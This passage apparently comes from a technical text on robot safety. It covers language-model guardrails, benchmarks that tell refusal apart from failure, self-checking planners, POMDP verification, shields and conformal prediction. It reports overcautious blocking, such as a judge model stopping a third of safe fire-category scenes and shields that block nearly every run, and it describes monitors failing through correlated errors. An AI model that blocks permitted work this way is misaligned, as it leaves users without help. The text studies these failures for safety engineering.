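A model that reads rules well doesn't also have to enforce them. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), leaves enforcement to a solver, a program that finds plans satisfying logical constraints. It works in three steps:

1. People write general rules in ordinary language.
2. A language model reads the rules together with a description of the robot's surroundings, and writes constraints about the particular objects and rooms there.
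3. The solver compares the robot's plan with the constraints. If they conflict, it looks for a plan that satisfies the constraints and stays as close as possible to what the user wanted.

The constraints are in *temporal logic*, which describes what must be true over time. Suppose the general rule is "keep things that burn away from heat", and the kitchen contains a teddy bear and a stove. The model might write:

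□(the stove is hot → ¬(the bear is on the stove))

Here □ means "always", as in the proofs about the ranked laws. The solver would then reject any plan that puts the bear on the stove while the stove is hot, regardless of how the planner justified it.

In experiments, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent, without making the robot worse at safe tasks.

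This division lets an engineer inspect the uncertain part of the work, the translation into constraints, before the robot moves. The solver then applies the constraints in the same way every time, but it can't correct a bad translation. For example, a model might translate the rule "ask before entering a bedroom" as "the robot stays out of the bedroom *until* it has permission". In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires that permission eventually arrives. The solver can't guarantee that, so it might find no acceptable plan, even for a robot that only has to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The correct operator is a weaker "until", which also allows the robot to stay out for ever.

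That mistake causes a false stop. A missed hazard is more likely when the model leaves something out. If the description of the kitchen omits a second hot ring, the model writes no constraint for it, and the solver accepts a plan that puts the bear on that ring.

*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists other systems, including Safety Chip and CORE. Safety Chip checks each proposed action against temporal rules and, after a violation, prompts the planner to try again. CORE identifies unsafe regions in the robot's view and filters the motion commands accordingly. It uses ordinary-language knowledge in a kind of filter that otherwise needs a hand-written distance formula.

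### Refusing and failing

Suppose a robot is told to put a toy bear on a hot stove but drops it on the way. Nothing burns, so a test that checks only the outcome would count this as safe, even though a more skilful robot with the same model would have started a fire.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) separates refusal from failure by testing robots on pairs of scenes that require the same movement. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a cooktop in the second. If it can do the first task but makes no move towards completing the second, it has probably refused. The benchmark contains 51 tasks with seven kinds of hazard derived from ISO 13482 and a Google DeepMind report. The main experiments used ten pairs.

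The benchmark also records how far the robot gets. An *attempt* means its hand comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. A *commit* means it reaches a position where the harm is about to happen. *Success* means it completes the task, which in an unsafe scene means causing the harm.

The safety ranking of two models can change depending on whether they are compared by how often they reach the middle stage, commit, or by how often they complete the hazard. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, a model called NORA reached the commit stage in 62 per cent of runs, compared with 46 per cent for one called VLA-Adapter. NORA completed the hazard slightly less often, in 34 per cent of runs compared with 36 per cent, because it was clumsier.

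The researchers trained four vision-language-action models on demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at these tasks, they also completed the unsafe versions more often. The same happened on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. A model called π0 completed 46.0 per cent of safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of unsafe ones. Safe examples had taught it how to hand things over but not which objects to keep from a baby, and when a soft dummy stood in for the baby, it completed 89 per cent of safe handovers and 82 per cent of unsafe ones.

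Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, starts to move, and returns to its starting position. On the real arm, unsafe completions fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, while safe completions stayed about the same, at 47.4 per cent. In simulation, the share of unsafe runs in which π0 reached the commit stage fell from 61 to 6 per cent.

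This is a large improvement for a simple change. However, the figures for the real arm count only completed hazards, which is the measure the researchers warn about. Most of the remaining failures in simulation were in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions look or sound alike, including handovers to a baby. The model may have learned which scenes resemble the unsafe examples without learning what makes those examples unsafe. If so, it could fail with a hazard that nobody demonstrated.

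The second remedy was to have a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, check the instruction and the camera image at the start of the task and again about every 20 steps. If it classified the task as unsafe, the robot held still.

| Kind of hazard | Unsafe scenes the judge caught | Safe scenes it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
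| Injury to people or animals | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The lowest result, zero for property, matters least here because that category covers mistakes like throwing away a ring, which injure nobody. The judge missed a quarter of chemical hazards, such as mixing cleaning products, which is more serious. It also blocked a third of the safe scenes in the fire category, which would make a kitchen robot very frustrating to use.

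The judge relied heavily on the wording of the instruction. Given only the words, it caught 91.6 per cent of unsafe scenes and blocked 25.0 per cent of safe ones. Adding the image reduced these figures to 83.3 and 13.8 per cent, and with the image alone it caught only 24.2 per cent of unsafe scenes. That is worrying for household robots, because people often give vague instructions. The instruction "put the phone on the cooktop" states the hazard, but a robot told to "tidy the kitchen" could put the phone there even though the instruction mentions neither the phone nor the cooktop.

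A robot can also refuse for the wrong reason. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, counts a refusal as safe only if the model declined because of the danger. A model fails if it declines to put a bear on the stove because it can't find the bear. The benchmark also records harm at any step, even if the robot stops afterwards. A vision-language-action model outputs only movements and can't give a reason, so the benchmark treats it as having declined if its gripper stays within 3 centimetres of the starting point and touches nothing. A model that has frozen would pass this test, so the benchmark also includes safe scenes, where freezing means failing the task.

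### A planner that checks itself

The planner itself could review each action before carrying it out, which would take fewer resources than using any other judge. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The instructions in IS-Bench are harmless, but the robot can create hazards while following them, for example by leaving a burner on after cooking or touching an outlet with wet hands.

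Without any checking, the planner completed 65.6 per cent of tasks but only 3.1 per cent safely, so about 19 out of 20 completed tasks broke a safety condition. When the planner checked its own actions, safe completions rose to 7.1 per cent. If the test had about 30 tasks, as the percentages suggest, self-checking added one safe completion. When the planner compared several possible continuations before acting, it completed only 21.9 per cent of tasks, none of them safely.

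Self-checking probably did poorly because planning and reviewing depend on the same knowledge. For example, one task is to put a peach from the fridge on a dirty plate, which the robot should wipe first. A planner that leaves out the wiping probably won't notice the omission when it reviews the plan.

Lee and colleagues trained the planner to make better choices instead:

1. The planner attempts tasks in simulation, and conditions written in a formal language detect safety violations.
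2. A second model, GPT-4o, finds the step that caused the violation and writes a short piece of advice.
3. The simulator goes back to that step, and the planner uses the advice to propose a safer action.
4. The researchers remove the advice and train the planner to prefer the safer action in the same situation.

If *h* is the situation, *y*⁺ the safer action, *y*⁻ the original one, and π the probability that the planner gives to an action, training aims to increase

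log π(*y*⁺ | *h*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *h*).

Both actions start from the same situation, so the planner learns from the one choice that made the difference. The other training methods gave the planner less precise information. A planner trained to imitate safe runs wiped the plate but then placed the peach on it over and over. One trained to prefer whole safe runs to unsafe ones put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped.

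SafeBranch raised safe completions to 28.1 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for imitation and none for comparing whole runs. But the planner trained with SafeBranch completed 59.4 per cent of these tasks overall, so more than half of its completed tasks broke a safety condition. With unfamiliar target objects, safe completions were 4.8 per cent for the untrained planner, 8.2 per cent with self-checking and 46.9 per cent with SafeBranch.

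The method also depends on formal rules, because someone had to write the conditions that detect violations. These conditions are easier to check in a simulator, which records exactly whether a plate is dirty. The planner then uses what it learned there in settings where nobody could evaluate the conditions.

Lee and colleagues say an advantage of the trained planner is that it needs no checker while it runs, which saves time. For a safety engineer, leaving out the checker removes the only part that can overrule a bad plan. Better training means fewer bad plans for a checker to catch, but the checker is still needed.

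### Screening short sequences of movements

A planner like the one in SafeBranch proposes steps such as "wipe the plate", which a model can compare with a written rule. A vision-language-action model instead proposes the next few movements as a list of numbers. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that evaluates such a list before the robot carries it out.

The checker receives the instruction, the camera image, the robot's own position and the proposed movements. It estimates the probability that the movements are acceptable, and how much they would raise or lower the robot's chances of completing the task. If the movements fail the check, the robot's model proposes others, up to a limited number of tries.

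This checker learns from scored trial runs rather than from written rules. The score for each short sequence in a run is the reward during the sequence plus the reward the robot can expect afterwards, minus the reward it could expect before. If the robot collides with something or drops an object, the expected future reward counts as zero. Sequences shortly before a failure also get a penalty, which is largest for those closest to the failure. The penalty matters because a bad grip may look fine until the object falls a few seconds later.

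Sun and colleagues report that, on a set of simulated tasks, the checker let through only 2 per cent of unacceptable sequences. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.79 to 37.62 per cent. Each check took 183.9 milliseconds on average, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 9 centimetres. Each new proposal requires another check.

Most tasks still failed, so catching bad sequences didn't help much when the robot's model couldn't generate a better one. "Unacceptable" also means unlikely to lead to a good result for the task. If the task is to put the bear on the stove, a smooth and accurate movement towards the stove would probably pass. Pre-VLA can therefore complement a constitution, which might forbid the task but can't be used to detect a bad grip.

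### Where to use a model as a checker

The main argument for these checks is that they cover a wide range of hazards. A vision-language model can apply a one-sentence principle to thousands of objects, including some that came on the market after the robot did. It could also detect a hazard that has no specific rule, such as a dog lead stretched across a corridor.

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that robots doing specialised work need knowledge of the field as well as common sense. A model with only general knowledge would treat a glass of water as harmless, but water can choke a care-home resident who has trouble swallowing. A nurse can add the written rule "give Mrs Hill only thickened drinks" without programming anything, but the robot still has to recognise Mrs Hill and the drink.

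The most serious objection to using AI models as judges is that they make errors. The judge in HazardArena caught 83.3 per cent of unsafe scenes and blocked 13.8 per cent of safe ones. At those rates, if one task in 1,000 were hazardous, about one alarm in 170 would be real. A robot that did 100 safe tasks a day would stop wrongly about 14 times. Real homes should produce fewer false alarms, because the benchmark's safe scenes deliberately resemble its unsafe ones, and newer models may do better. But people who get used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss real ones.

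Delay is a problem mainly for decisions about movement. Large models take time to answer, and switching to a small one isn't always a solution. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was 20 per cent less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising likely injuries. Most benchmarks also wait for the model to answer, although people in a home keep moving. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists one, RT-Safe, that keeps a simulated world moving while the model works. A delay of several seconds hardly matters for a decision such as whether to start cooking, so a large model can make that check while a faster one handles the movements.

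The planner and checker may also make the same mistake. If one model does both jobs and mistakes the bear for an oven glove, it will propose putting the bear beside the pan and then approve the proposal. A model from another company may help, but many models learn from similar text and images, so their errors are probably not independent. The two cameras facing the same low sun had this problem too. Pre-VLA saves time by reusing a large model's internal picture of the scene, which creates a related risk. If the planner uses the same picture, neither the planner nor Pre-VLA can respond to something missing from it.

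*LEASH* gives the planner and three separate checks the same written safety policy. This keeps the planner from repeatedly proposing actions that the checks will block, and people have only one document to maintain. But if the policy doesn't mention a hazard, all three checks may miss it.

A designer can reduce these risks by letting the model add restrictions but never remove them. The model may make the robot stop, slow down or ask a person, but it can't approve a movement that the distance check has rejected. An error by the model then either stops the robot unnecessarily or leaves it as safe as it would have been without the model. Distance checks don't cover a stove, so it needs a separate safeguard. A temperature sensor could prevent the robot from putting anything down on a hot ring unless a person has confirmed that the object is a pan. The robot would have to ask more often, but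 it wouldn't put the bear on the hot stove even if all its models misidentified the bear as a pan lid.

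## Checking decisions made under uncertainty

A robot can use a temperature sensor to check whether a stove ring is hot, but many decisions depend on something no sensor measures directly. The robotic chair's rule is "do not set off unless the passenger is properly seated", but the chair has only a cushion reading and a camera image, and both are sometimes wrong. A checker that applies the rule literally must either treat the sensor readings as fact, which led to the handbag accident, or prevent the chair from leaving, because no reading completely rules out a perched passenger.

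Engineers therefore apply the rule to the robot's *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world it cannot observe directly. The check becomes:

act only if P(harm | belief) ≤ limit

For the chair, the probability of harm is the probability that the passenger is badly seated multiplied by the probability that a badly seated passenger gets hurt when the chair moves. The calculation below covers only the probability of bad seating, so its limit is on the probability that the chair leaves with a badly seated passenger, whether or not the passenger falls.

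### Is the passenger seated?

Suppose 90 per cent of passengers are properly seated when the chair is about to leave. The cushion sensor reports "seated" for 99 per cent of properly seated passengers and 5 per cent of badly seated ones. The camera does so for 95 and 10 per cent, respectively. Both sensors now report "seated".

In a million planned departures, 900,000 passengers would be properly seated. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both would report "seated" for 846,450 of those passengers (900,000 × 0.99 × 0.95). Both would also report "seated" for 500 of the 100,000 badly seated passengers (100,000 × 0.05 × 0.10). The chance that a passenger is badly seated when both sensors report "seated" is therefore 500 in 846,950, or about 0.06 per cent.

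But suppose the camera always repeats the cushion's reading. Then the chair would get two "seated" reports for 891,000 properly seated passengers and 5,000 badly seated ones, and the chance of error would be about 0.56 per cent. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the chair would have to stay, although the same readings would allow it to leave if the sensors' errors were independent. The decision therefore depends on an assumption about how the sensors fail.

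The truth probably lies in between. If the camera still recognises 95 per cent of properly seated passengers, the chair stays within the limit as long as the camera misjudges no more than 17 per cent of the badly seated passengers whom the cushion also misjudges. The camera misjudges 10 per cent of all badly seated passengers, so a modest dependence between its errors and the cushion's is enough to exceed the limit. In a trial with 1,000 badly seated people, the cushion would misjudge about 50. The camera would also misjudge about 5 of those 50 if the errors were independent and 8 or 9 at the limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

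Choosing a better sensor can make the assumption of independent errors less important. Suppose a contact sensor in the backrest responds to 98 per cent of properly seated passengers and 10 per cent of the others. Together, the backrest and cushion sensors reduce the chance of error to 0.06 per cent, even without the camera. This calculation also assumes independent errors, but that is more plausible here because a person perched on the front edge of the seat presses on the cushion without touching the backrest.

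The result also depends on the starting figure of 90 per cent. In a home with frailer residents, where only 80 per cent sit properly, the chance of error with independent sensors rises to 0.13 per cent, so the same chair with the same readings would have to stay.

### Who sets the limit, and for which period

ISO's rules give no general figure, so the manufacturer has to choose a limit and defend it. In research, the experimenters usually choose one. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), for example, describes a robot that uses a hand-picked risk level when asking a person to confirm which object they mean. That is reasonable if a mistake means picking up the wrong cup, but if a mistake can break a hip, the limit is a judgement about acceptable harm that engineers shouldn't make alone, as with the thresholds for ranked principles.

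A limit also means little unless it is tied to a period of time. A chair that makes ten trips a day makes 3,650 a year. At 0.1 per cent per departure, it would leave with a badly seated passenger three or four times a year on average, and a company with 100 such chairs would have about one wrong departure a day. To make wrong departures as rare as the dangerous failures that performance level d allows, the designers would need a limit of about one in 400,000 departures, which is far stricter than the two sensors in the example can support.

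### When the state is hidden

The standard model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. As Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, define it, a POMDP has four parts:

- a finite set of states, such as "seated" and "perched"
- a finite set of actions, such as "drive", "wait" and "ask"
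- a finite set of observations, such as the possible sensor readings
- a function T(*o*, *q*′ | *q*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *q* leads to state *q*′ and produces observation *o*

The robot knows its actions and observations but not the states. If *b*(*q*) is the probability it assigns to state *q*, it updates its belief after each action and observation:

*b*′(*q*′) = Σ *b*(*q*) T(*o*, *q*′ | *q*, *a*) / P(*o* | *b*, *a*)

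The sum runs over all the old states *q*. The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

This formula extends the seated-passenger calculation over time. Suppose the chair has received both "seated" reports, with independent errors, and then waits ten seconds for a lift. During the wait, 2 per cent of properly seated passengers lean forward, and nobody who was leaning sits back. The probability that the passenger is badly seated rises from 0.06 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, so the permission to leave has expired. A new "seated" report from the cushion reduces the probability to 0.11 per cent, just above the limit, and a new one from the camera reduces it to about 0.01 per cent. The chair therefore needs to check both sensors again. These reduced figures are optimistic, because a sensor that was wrong about the passenger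 once may well be wrong again.

### What a computer can work out

If a robot could observe the state directly, a computer could calculate the highest probability of reaching a dangerous state in time that grows only moderately with the size of the model. A hidden state makes this much harder, since even a model with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it even harder than NP-complete problems. It also shows that a robot most likely can't make the best decisions efficiently while operating, even with unlimited computation beforehand.

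With no time limit, some questions have no general method of solution. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) considers whether the probability of ever reaching a bad state stays below a threshold such as 0.1 for every *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that relies only on observations. This question is *undecidable*, meaning that no computer program can answer it correctly for every model, however long it runs. Intuitively, this is because the best choice may depend on the whole history of observations, which keeps growing. Approximation doesn't help in general, because no program can reliably distinguish models where the highest probability is above two thirds from models where it is below one third.

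This is less discouraging for safety engineers than it sounds. Bork and colleagues' question covers every possible policy, including one that tries to cause harm. Fijalkow and colleagues address a different question, and report that a computer can approximate how safe the best possible policy could be for every POMDP. A manufacturer also only needs to verify the planner it intends to sell. If that planner has a finite number of memory states, combining it with the POMDP gives a finite Markov chain, as *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) explains. Standard tools can analyse a Markov chain, which is a model with probabilities but no choices. However, a planner based on a large neural network has far too many internal states to list. Designing a planner is also harder than checking one. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013)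 notes that questions about probability thresholds remain undecidable when engineers search among all planners with finite memory.

Engineers can also settle for an upper bound on the risk. Bork and colleagues' method can explore the possible beliefs up to some point and assume that everything beyond it ends in the bad state. The result may overstate the risk but never understates it, so a robot passes if the result is below the limit. In their nine-state example, a policy that ignores history reaches the target with a probability of about 58 per cent, and changing the first move raises this to about 64 per cent. Some policy achieves 65 per cent, but none achieves 70. The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute upper and lower bounds of this kind, though there is no general guarantee that the two will meet.

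Two special cases are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that a computer can approximate the highest probability of reaching a given state if the robot, once it knows its current state, can always keep track of it from its actions and observations. *Revelations* (2024) studies models in which the robot is certain to learn the exact state eventually, which stops information loss from building up for ever. A chair could come close to this second case if a carer confirmed the passenger's posture at every stop, but not if it relied only on its sensors all day.

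Designers should be careful with *discounting*, a common shortcut that gives later events less weight. With a discount of 1 per cent per step, an accident after 100 steps counts only 37 per cent as much as an accident now. Discounting is more suitable for profits than for injuries. Bork and colleagues call it inadequate for some safety analyses because it understates late harm. However, *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) reports that the AI community's tools for POMDPs focus on discounted goals.

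### Probabilistic model checking

A *probabilistic model checker* calculates how likely a robot is to reach a dangerous state, not only whether it can. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, apply this to a robot that leads a hospital patient along a corridor. The danger is that the patient becomes exhausted and passes out while the robot keeps going. They write the question as a formula:

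P≤*t* [◇ (passed_out ∧ (starting ∨ moving))]

Here ◇ means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula stands for the probability that, within *t* seconds, the patient passes out while the robot is starting or moving. Their tool estimates this probability from many simulated runs. In the model, the patient follows the robot at 65 centimetres per second, would be exhausted after about 15 minutes of continuous walking, and recovers whenever the robot stops.

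The probability is negligible over the first 5 minutes but exceeds 90 per cent after 2 hours, so whether the robot passes can depend on *t*. A walk to a doctor's office probably takes a few minutes, whereas the two-hour figure assumes an infinitely long corridor, so *t* should match the longest trip a patient might really make. Lestingi and colleagues also suggest that the robot stop and let the patient rest when the gap between them grows too large.

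A calculation like this is done before the robot moves, so it can't account for the patient's condition that day. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (Yang and Holvoet, 2022) compares it with checking during operation. Both approaches use the same description of how a robot makes decisions. In the static approach, the user supplies the robot's starting beliefs and goals, and software generates every state that could follow. PRISM or Storm can then calculate probabilities over all these states. In the runtime approach, the sensors supply the beliefs, and the software generates only the next state and checks that it satisfies the safety rules. This should be fast enough for a working robot and avoids generating an enormous number of states, but it doesn't calculate probabilities. When they published this research preview, Yang and Holvoet had tried an early version of the static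 approach on two examples and had not finished the runtime one.

Yang and Holvoet's runtime check also converts sensor data into plain statements before it applies the rules. The chair would receive "the passenger is seated" without being told whether the chance of error was 0.06 or 0.56 per cent. One way to keep that information is to work out in advance which actions are safe in each state, then weight those answers by the probability the robot currently assigns to each state.

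### Shields

A *shield* is a checker that removes unsafe actions from the planner's options, using a model of what each action can lead to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for agents that learn by trial and error without observing the full state. The shield tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the agent will still have a strategy guaranteed to avoid every bad state and eventually reach its goal.

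Whether such certainty is possible depends only on the set of possible states, so the question is decidable even with no time limit, although the computation can take exponentially long. To avoid bad states, the designers only need a model that includes every transition that can really happen. They don't need to know any probabilities, and extra transitions in the model do no harm. In the experiments, agents without a shield sometimes behaved unsafely even after training, and even when they received a list of the possible states.

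For the chair, however, "perched" is always a possible state, so this shield would never let it leave. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that it treats a state with a probability of 49 per cent the same as one with 0.01 per cent. Their own shield allows an action if the probability that it is safe reaches a threshold β. If *b*(*s*) is the belief in state *s*, and χ(*s*, *a*) is 1 when action *a* is safe in that state and 0 when it isn't, the condition is:

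Σ *b*(*s*) χ(*s*, *a*) ≥ β

The shield applies this test to a whole range of beliefs, because the sensors' error rates come from a limited number of labelled examples. Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the method with two states, which can stand for "seated" and "perched". At the start, the probability of "seated" is between 40 and 60 per cent. The sensor reports "seated" with a probability of 70 to 90 per cent if the passenger is seated and 20 to 40 per cent if not. After such a report, the probability of "seated" is at least

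(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54 per cent

and at most 87 per cent. With β at 60 per cent, the shield keeps the chair where it is. A calculation from the midpoint of each range would give 73 per cent and let it go.

Several shields were tested in simulation. In one task, an aircraft had to follow the centre line of a runway for 20 steps, using a camera system that often misjudged the aircraft's position. The table shows each shield's results at the setting that gave it the fewest failures over 200 runs.

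| Basis of the shield | Left the safe area | Stuck with every action blocked | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One belief, using average error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All beliefs consistent with the data | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

A shield based only on possible states blocked almost every run from the first step. Using the full range of beliefs made the aircraft safer than using a single belief, but a quarter of the runs still failed, so a shield can't make up for very poor perception. In another simulation, where observations didn't show whether the agent was about to crash or run out of fuel, the agent finished safely in 97 per cent of runs with a simple shield based on the latest observation. The more cautious shields avoided failures mainly by blocking the agent.

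The mathematical guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. If each permitted action is safe with probability β and a safe action keeps the robot in the safe area with probability γ, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for *H* steps is (βγ)^*H*. Even with γ at 1 and β at 0.95, the highest setting in these tests, the guaranteed chance is only 36 per cent over 20 steps. The method is also slow. Scarbro and Mangal could run the full version on models with 16 and 50 states but not on those with 82 and 344. Shields for several robots face similar limits. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports no collisions, but only with two or three robots on grids of at most 25 squares.

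### Conformal prediction

All these methods need a model of the world, which designers rarely have for a robot that takes spoken instructions. *Conformal prediction* instead uses a set of past cases to decide how many possible answers a robot must keep considering. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot run by a language model should ask a person. In the paper's example, the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

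1. The designers collect *N* calibration cases and label the right action in each.
2. For each case, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is the threshold *q*.
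4. In a new case, the robot keeps every action in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

With 99 calibration cases and an ε of 10 per cent, *q* is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both options, so it asks.

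The method keeps the right action with a guaranteed probability of at least 1 − ε, even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. Formally, the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

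A strict limit on the error rate requires many cases. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the designers need at least 999. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every option. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label.

The researchers tested the method on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, aiming for a correct plan in 85 per cent of trials. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials, chose a correct plan in 87 per cent and completed the task in 76 per cent. Without help, it chose a correct plan in 62 per cent and completed the task in 51 per cent. Completion rates were lower because the robot could not always carry out the plan it chose, although the guarantee assumes that it can. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's description of the scene is accurate and that people answer correctly. When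 the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which is less suited to this kind of multiple-choice question, the plans still met the target, but the robot needed help in 86 per cent of trials.

The guarantee gives only limited assurance of safety because it covers all cases together, including those where a person helps. If the right action is missing from a list of several options, the person can stop the robot, so the most dangerous errors are those where the robot acts alone. The robot acted alone in 33 per cent of the kitchen trials, so a 15 per cent overall error rate would allow up to 45 per cent of those unassisted decisions to be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of task. If 1 per cent of a robot's tasks involve medicines, it could get all of them wrong and still meet a 95 per cent target.

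Robots also make many decisions in a row, and each one affects what they observe next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each task by the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise calibrates its failure detector on complete runs, because the steps within a run are not independent.

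*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses robots that understand an instruction but lack the skill to carry it out. The system takes several sequences of movements proposed by the robot's control model, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model compare the results with the instruction. It also adds the option "none of the above". If conformal prediction leaves one sequence, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks for a demonstration and learns from it. The researchers report a 30 per cent improvement in ambiguous situations over methods without calibration. *CPNav* (November 2026) applied conformal prediction to the individual movements of a robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object. Earlier methods mostly used such confidence estimates to decide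 when to stop searching.

### When new cases differ from the old

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, which is hard to ensure for a robot. For example, if the chair's designers calibrate it in summer, the calibration cases won't include the thick coats people start wearing in November. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds for a two-armed robot. It lists changing surroundings, operators' behaviour, wear and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use.

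A robot can itself cause the difference between the calibration cases and those in use. Suppose the designers calibrate the chair while it asks every passenger to sit back, then program it to ask only when it is unsure. Badly seated passengers will now be more common than in the calibration cases, and the old threshold may no longer hold. Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by estimating the sensor's error rate separately for each state. A change in how many passengers perch doesn't affect how often the camera misreads a perched one, though a new coat might.

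The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a different application, that if this distance is at most ρ, the guaranteed probability falls by at most ρ. A ρ of 1 per cent hardly matters when the guarantee is 85 per cent, but when the error rate is limited to 0.1 per cent, it could raise that rate to 1.1 per cent, eleven times the limit.

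Designers can widen the margins to allow for some change in conditions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) widens the margins around predicted movements and triggers a safety override if any movement within them would break a rule. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) use a generative model to produce data for changed surroundings and widen the margins to cover that model's errors. In a simulator, their method kept robots safe under several kinds of change. Both approaches need some bound on how different the new conditions can be, which calibration data from the old conditions can't provide.

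### Chance, ignorance and the unlisted

The probabilities in a belief can express chance or ignorance. For example, if 2 per cent of passengers lean forward during a ten-second wait, whether a particular passenger does so is a matter of chance, and studying more passengers won't change that. The designers might also not know whether the figure is 2 or 5 per cent, but more data would reduce this ignorance. A robot that uses a single number for both can't distinguish an estimate based on 20 trials from one based on 20,000.

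In the seated-passenger example, suppose the camera's 10 per cent error rate comes from 10 mistakes in a trial with 100 badly seated people. Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to calculate the range of true rates compatible with such a count. At 95 per cent confidence, the range is about 5 to 18 per cent. At the upper end, the chance of error rises from 0.06 to 0.104 per cent, so the chair fails the 0.1 per cent limit even if the sensors' errors are independent and every other number is exact.

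Rare events are the hardest to learn about. An event that happens once in 10,000 trips has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 test trips. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a similar limit for certificates that a system will eventually reach a target state. When the probabilities are unknown, no fixed number of samples is enough for every model of a given size, because a transition that determines whether the system reaches the target can always be too rare to show up reliably. Checking a proposed certificate by sampling is no easier than finding one. Engineers need information from other sources, such as a physical reason why the event can't happen or a lower limit on its probability.

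A belief can also leave out the true state. If the chair's model contains only "seated" and "perched", their probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, even when the passenger has a child on their lap. If both sensors report "seated", the chair will assign that state a high probability because its model contains no better explanation.

Designers can add a state called "something else", like the extra option in the robots that ask for help, but they then have to give it a probability. Suppose unlisted dangerous situations make both sensors report "seated" half the time. The chair can meet the 0.1 per cent limit only if such situations occur in fewer than about one trip in 1,400. Designers can't measure that rate from trials of the listed situations, even though it can matter more than the sensors' error rates.

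Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, argue that robots in open environments should monitor whether their assumptions still apply, and switch to a safe fallback when they don't. For the chair, a total weight far above the passenger's usual weight would be a reason to ask, even if the model has no "child on lap" state to explain the reading.

### Worst-case or probabilistic limits

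A worst-case limit forbids an action if any possible state would make it dangerous. It needs no error rates and no assumption that sensors fail independently, which are the weakest parts of the seated-passenger calculation. Its protection also doesn't weaken with repetition, whereas a thousand chairs that each have a small chance of tipping over will eventually injure somebody. An inspector can check a worst-case limit more easily too, because they only have to examine a list of possibilities.

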